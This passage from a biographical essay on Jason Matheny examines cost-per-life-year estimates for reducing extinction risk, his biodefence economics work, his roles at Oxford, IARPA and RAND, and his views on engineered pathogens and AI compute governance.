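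These replies don't fully remove the worry. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that if future generations count in full, reducing the risk is worth extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on this argument. They also think governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports doing much more to prevent catastrophes.

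### Counting only the living

In his 2005 paper with Chan, Matheny accepted for the sake of argument that it is good to create lives worth living. The extinction paper depends on that premise, because almost all the life-years in it belong to people who do not exist yet and may never exist. Many philosophers think that creating happy people has little or no value compared with making existing people happier.

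In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis tested how strong the case remains on that view. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average of 32.5 years left, so extinction would deprive them of 247 billion life-years. Lewis assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction this century and supposed that spending $1 billion a year would cut it by a hundredth, to 0.99 percent. He estimated a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year saved, with a mean of $9,200. He judged this less cost-effective than the best global health programmes but more cost-effective than much of rich countries' medical spending.

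Lewis stressed how rough the estimate was, and it doesn't justify the spending in Matheny's example. With 247 billion life-years at stake instead of 16 quadrillion, the asteroid system would cost about $160,000 per life-year. This figure differs so much from Lewis's mainly because Lewis assumed a risk 10,000 times as large as the asteroid risk Matheny used. Someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has reason to worry about extinction if the risk is near 1 percent a century, but little reason to spend $20 billion on a risk of one in a million.

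### Later estimates

Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied Matheny's method to biological weapons, the danger he had ranked highest. They estimated that a century of better health systems around the world would cost $250 billion, and assumed that this would cut the risk of extinction by only 1 percent. Without discounting, each life-year saved would cost between 12 cents and $1,600, depending on which of three estimates of the risk they used. The lowest costs came from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, where the median participant put the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 at 2 percent. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the cost per life-year rose to between $1,300 and $52,000 using the survey, and to between $190,000 and $16 million using the two more conservative estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggested paying for more research before committing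 large sums.

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, replaced Matheny's hypothetical system with the asteroid searches astronomers had carried out since the mid-1990s, at a cost of about $600 million. Before those searches, the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide would hit the Earth within a century was about 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry assumed that such an impact had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, that humanity's future on Earth would include 10¹⁴ lives, and that advance warning had a 5 percent chance of preventing the harm. The result was $18,000 per life saved.

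Spread over an 80-year life, $18,000 is $225 per life-year, or 90 times Matheny's figure. The actual searches were far cheaper than his system, but Newberry was much less confident that a large asteroid would cause extinction or that anyone could stop it. Matheny had assumed that an impact would certainly cause extinction, but no scientific consensus supports that. People live in very varied places and have technology that might help some of them survive. The 5 percent is only a placeholder, so the new figure is no more reliable than the old one.

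Newberry also made an estimate that excludes extinction. Asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide hit the Earth far more often than larger ones, with a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. One of them might kill a quarter of humanity. Counting only those deaths, the searches cost about $31,600 per life saved. The best charities can save a life for about $3,500, but American government programmes commonly value one at around $9 million. The searches were therefore worth the money by ordinary government standards, even without Matheny's argument about future generations.

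They have also removed most of the risk he wrote about. Astronomers have tracked more than 95 percent of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide and very probably all of those over 10 kilometres. Newberry puts the remaining risk of extinction this century at about 1 in 150 million and the cost of dealing with it at just under $1,800 per life. That cost is probably too low, because the 1 in 150 million comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), where it is an upper limit on the chance of an impact, and Newberry had earlier assumed that only 1 percent of such impacts would cause extinction. Applying that 1 percent raises the cost to about $180,000 per life. In Matheny's original calculation, a risk of 1 in 150 million would raise the cost from $2.50 to $375 per life-year, even if every impact killed everyone.

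The United States spent about $4 million a year on asteroid detection in the mid-2000s, and an article that Newberry cites reported in 2019 that NASA's planetary defence budget had grown by more than 4,000 percent in ten years. In October 2026 NASA was still building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope to find asteroids and comets that come near the Earth. Most of those left to find are too small to threaten humanity's survival. According to UVA Darden's *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection*, there are an estimated 150,000 smaller asteroids, and astronomers have located almost none of them.

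## From biosecurity to Oxford and government, 2007 onward

Matheny wrote the extinction paper while a doctoral student in health economics at Johns Hopkins and a consultant to the Center for Biosecurity, a Baltimore research group belonging to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. According to his Lifeboat Foundation biography from those years, his job there was to assess and reduce the risks of biological weapons and pandemics, and much of what he published on the subject was about money.

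Matheny and the physicians Eric Toner and Richard Waldhorn, for example, estimated what a severe influenza pandemic would do to the finances of American hospitals. Federal planners thought such a pandemic might infect 90 million people and hospitalize 9.9 million, in a country with about a million hospital beds. Hospitals would lose money by postponing planned admissions and treating uninsured patients who could not pay. *Pandemic Flu Would Have Severe Financial Consequences for Hospitals* (2007), the press release preserved by FluTrackers, gives a net loss of around $4 billion. That is only about $400 per patient admitted, but some hospitals might not have had the cash to survive it.

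### Drugs for diseases nobody has

A company that develops a smallpox drug has no patients to sell it to and may never have any. In *Incentives for biodefense countermeasure development* (2007), Matheny and his co-authors argued that existing federal policies had not led drug companies to invest enough in such products. They wanted Congress to expand BioShield, the programme that buys finished biodefence products, until those products earned about as much as commercial drugs. They also proposed priority review vouchers, which a company could either sell or use to get a faster government review of another, more profitable drug. Under a third proposal, "Virtual Pharma", the government would manage each project itself and hire separate firms for research, development and production.

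The amount of money needed to develop drugs depends on how often they fail. In *Cost/success projections for US biodefense countermeasure development* (2008), Matheny, Mair and Smith used the industry's past failure rates to link the government's budget to its chance of getting the products it wanted. Matheny used newer data to revisit the problem in his doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Pharmaceutical Development* (2013).

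The method uses the historical approval rate for drugs that enter human trials, which is about one in four. If each candidate independently has a 25 percent chance of approval, the chance that at least one of *n* candidates succeeds is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. That is 68 percent for four candidates and 90 percent for eight, so the second four add much less than the first four for the same cost.

Matheny and his co-authors counted 32 candidates that might meet eight federal requirements for drugs and vaccines against infectious threats. The existing candidates had a 90 percent chance of producing an anthrax vaccine and a 67 percent chance of producing a smallpox antiviral. For one class of antibiotic there were no candidates, and therefore no chance. Raising the odds for every requirement would take many more candidates:

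| Chance of an approved product, for each requirement | Candidates added | Cost of trials over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 90 percent (existing candidates) | none | $4.2 billion |
| At least 70 percent | 19 | $5.8 billion |
| At least 80 percent | 35 | $7.2 billion |
| At least 90 percent | 64 | $9.8 billion |

Even in the last row, the chance of meeting all eight requirements is only 43 percent (0.9⁸), if each has a 90 percent chance and they are independent. The existing candidates alone would need $428 million in 2014, close to the $415 million the president had requested. Matheny thought Congress was unlikely to pay for the larger portfolios and that officials would have to choose which products mattered most, or make each one cheaper.

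One way to make them cheaper was to test them on fewer people. Matheny calculated that cutting a mid-stage drug trial by a quarter would save $12 million and lower the chance of detecting a harmful side effect by 8 percentage points. He argued that in an emergency a drug tested in a small trial is better than no drug, and American law already lets regulators release unapproved products in emergencies. But he assumed a side effect 10 percentage points more common among people who take the drug. Small trials are much worse at finding rarer harms, which would matter a great deal if the government gave a vaccine to millions of healthy people.

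Another chapter is relevant to the incentives he had recommended in 2007. The Orphan Drug Act rewards companies for developing drugs against diseases with fewer than 200,000 American cases, and other countries have widely imitated it. If the rewards worked, doctors should prescribe noticeably more drugs for diseases just under the threshold than for those just over it. Matheny and his supervisor, Bradley Herring, found no significant difference in 1985, 1996 or 2006. They suggested that the Act might have been counterproductive because it let companies charge monopoly prices for existing drugs. But their test was too imprecise to show that the Act had failed. For 2006, they estimated a difference of about 28,000 prescriptions, give or take 50,000.

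Matheny did accept discounting for money in his dissertation. Trials cost about $600 million for each approved drug, including the cost of failures, but he doubled this to $1.2 billion by charging 11 percent a year for money tied up while the trials run. He had refused to discount lives at all in the extinction paper. The two positions are consistent because, unlike years of life, the money could have been invested elsewhere in the meantime.

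### A short connection with Oxford

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) within Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, especially threats to its survival. The university closed it in April 2024. The documents closest to the events describe a smaller role for Matheny at FHI than some online biographies, which call him its former director of research. When he later visited as director of IARPA, FHI announced that he had been a research associate there from 2009 to 2010. The CV in his dissertation lists him as a visiting scholar at Oxford's James Martin School, which housed FHI, from 2008 to 2009, and at IARPA from 2009. His official biography for the U.S. Congress says only that he worked for Oxford University.

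He probably held a visiting position for about a year and may have kept the title for a while after moving to IARPA. The extinction paper came before the position on either set of dates. It appeared in 2007 under a Johns Hopkins affiliation, and Matheny wrote it as an outsider, although he had read Bostrom by then.

In September 2008, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, which Matheny wrote with Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, and Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade. Physicists were then preparing to switch on the Large Hadron Collider amid fears that it would create a black hole.

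Much of the article restates the 2007 paper for a wider public. It puts the chance that any one natural hazard will kill everyone at less than 1 in 100 million a year. Over a century, that limit comes to one in a million, the risk Matheny had assumed for asteroids. The three were more worried about human inventions, starting with engineered pathogens, for the reasons Matheny had already given. A natural epidemic tends to fade as it runs out of people to infect, but a pathogen that also lives in other species could reach even isolated survivors. This partly answers the objection that no disease could kill everybody.

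The article adds a list of policies and a reason to adopt them that doesn't depend on the 2007 paper's claims about future lives. Ćirković and colleagues called for taking nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert, putting safeguards on the machines that make DNA, detecting outbreaks sooner and watching new technologies for signs of danger. They wrote that most of these measures would also help against smaller disasters, so people should support them no matter how much they worry about extinction.

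They were less careful about asteroids, claiming that detecting and deflecting them costs less per life saved than most medicine. By Matheny's numbers, that is true only if one counts future people, though a few centuries of them is enough, and the article doesn't mention this condition. The case for bunkers and space colonies, which the article also recommends, depends on counting future people too.

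### A billion dollars in expectation

Matheny joined IARPA in 2009 as a programme manager. His CV shows that he had already consulted for Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory and joined study groups for the Pentagon and the US Army in 2008. In his 2017 talk to effective altruists, Matheny said he had considered researching dangerous technologies himself, but did not think he was especially good at it and thought others, such as Bostrom, were cleverer. He wondered how he could get more money to them, and "that's why I joined government."

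IARPA suited this plan. Its programme managers typically stay for no more than five years and control budgets of tens of millions of dollars, which they award to competing teams in universities and companies. Matheny, who had set out to donate most of his salary, said these budgets were far more than he could have expected to earn, let alone give away.

He recommended the same route to his audience. He said that fairly junior staff in the White House budget office and on congressional committees help make decisions worth billions, and that even a 10 percent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision "means a billion dollars in expectation". This is the same reasoning as in his argument about buying a chicken.

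But the $1 billion measures only how much money the official might influence, not how much better anyone will spend it. Suppose good advice would make the $10 billion do 5 percent more good. The expected gain is then worth $50 million (0.1 × $10 billion × 0.05). If the person who would otherwise have taken the job would have achieved half as much, choosing this career adds $25 million. With these invented figures, the argument still holds because $25 million is more than almost anyone can donate, but the benefit is a fortieth of the original $1 billion. An official with bad judgment would be expected to do more harm than good.

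Matheny made one allowance of this kind himself, supposing that money spent through an agency might do only a tenth as much good as money spent outside a bureaucracy. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), he later complained that research agencies neglect another, since their standard questions for new projects do not include whether someone else would do the work anyway.

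After reading the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had found that many forecasts of world events were barely better than chance, Matheny ran tournaments at IARPA to see which methods predicted best. Averaging many people's forecasts worked well, and averaging those of people with good records worked better. He estimated that since the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had cost trillions of dollars, improving forecasts by one percentage point would be worth tens of billions. Thousands of intelligence analysts used the resulting tools between about 2009 and 2019. By 2023 he knew of no similar effort in American intelligence, although Britain had started one. He told Statecraft that analysts liked the work but managers had little reason to continue it.

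His appeal to effective altruists raises a different concern. He told them that government had far too few people like them and invited anyone interested in national security or catastrophic risk to contact him. If a junior post really carries that much influence, everyone else has a stake in who fills it. By Matheny's own account, averaging judgments removes a shared bias only when the people making them have different information and ways of thinking. Officials from one movement, who have read the same books and use the same arithmetic, are likely to make the same mistakes. But he also asked for lawyers, sociologists and philosophers, and urged people to keep moving between government, industry and universities, which would reduce the problem.

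### Pathogens without extinction

Matheny has hardly changed his mind about engineered pathogens. The 2008 article warns that because pathogens reproduce, a small arsenal can become enormously destructive. As IARPA's director, he told The Cipher Brief that a hydrogen bomb left alone remains one bomb, whereas with biology "you can turn a small arsenal into a large one." He noted that the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people though nobody designed it to, and worried about what a skilled person who wanted to depopulate the world might make. In 2023 he told the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney that synthetic biology could produce pandemics worse than Covid or the 1918 influenza.

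His estimates of how easy this would be have become more alarming. In the earlier interview, he said recreating the 1918 virus would take technical skill and a few million dollars. In 2023 he told Statecraft that "anyone" could recreate smallpox or something worse with commercial equipment costing under $100,000. The falling price of making DNA supports his view that it has become easier, but "anyone" is an exaggeration, because buying the equipment does not give someone the skill he had mentioned before.

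In these statements, Matheny now seldom mentions the trillions of people who might never be born. He talks instead about tens of millions of deaths, or about a catastrophe that would derail two centuries of progress in health, income and literacy. An official has good reason to argue this way, because he needs the agreement of colleagues who have never considered the ethics of future generations. This approach also follows the 2008 article, which had already made a case for the same policies based on smaller disasters.

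He has supported protective technology just as consistently since his work on cultured meat, which was meant to make a harmful technology unnecessary. The safeguards on DNA machines that he and his co-authors proposed in 2008 became an IARPA programme called Fun GCAT, which had a budget of more than $50 million to develop software for identifying requests for dangerous DNA sequences. He would have preferred to start sooner. He told Statecraft that when engineers were developing the machines, nobody even asked whether they could build security in.

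At IARPA he required programme managers to say how long a rival state or a terrorist group would need to turn their invention into a weapon, and whether they would regret having made it if it leaked. He advised assuming at least a 10 percent chance that someone would steal any secret technology. At 10 percent, an invention is not worth making if the harm from its theft would be more than nine times the good it would do if kept secret.

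In the 2007 paper, Matheny calculated a cost per life-year, but in 2023 he offered the rule of thumb that a neglected problem is probably cheaper to solve than a popular one, since many people have already tried the popular one and failed. IARPA's experience gives this some support. Its researchers could not beat financial markets at predicting certain economic events, because companies were already spending billions on the same task, and he admitted that trying had been hubris. He saw more promise in predicting disease outbreaks, which was not profitable. The rule can mislead, though, because people also neglect problems that are hopeless or unimportant. The 2007 calculation involved guesswork, but it required him to state how likely success was.

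### The late arrival of AI

His views have changed most on AI. It appears in a single clause of the 2007 paper, and the 2008 article does not name it, mentioning only that advances in computing and neuroscience might speed up the invention of weapons. By 2017 he was listing AI accidents and autonomous weapons among the risks he wanted IARPA to study, and the agency had helped lead the White House's strategy for AI research.

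He has led RAND since July 2022, and has often spoken publicly about AI in that role. In his April 2023 Senate testimony, *Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons for which there were no reliable defences kept him up at night. This is similar to the fear in the 2008 article, with AI speeding up the weapons' development. He has also discussed whether developers can build safe behaviour into a model from the start, comparing this with the missed chance to secure DNA machines.

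His main proposal that year was to control computing power. Training a large model takes many advanced chips, which a few companies design and factories in Taiwan make with tools mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. He told the United States Studies Centre that cloud companies could therefore check who was renting their chips and whether a customer was designing a medicine or training a cyber weapon. This is the same idea as screening DNA orders, applied at a point few users can avoid.

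Matheny described this as a window of opportunity, which has since narrowed. He expected censorship to make it very difficult for Chinese developers to work at the state of the art, but by December 2026 they were only months behind the leading American companies and made the best models that anyone can download. A cloud company can inspect customers who train models on its chips, but not people who download a finished model and run it on their own machines.
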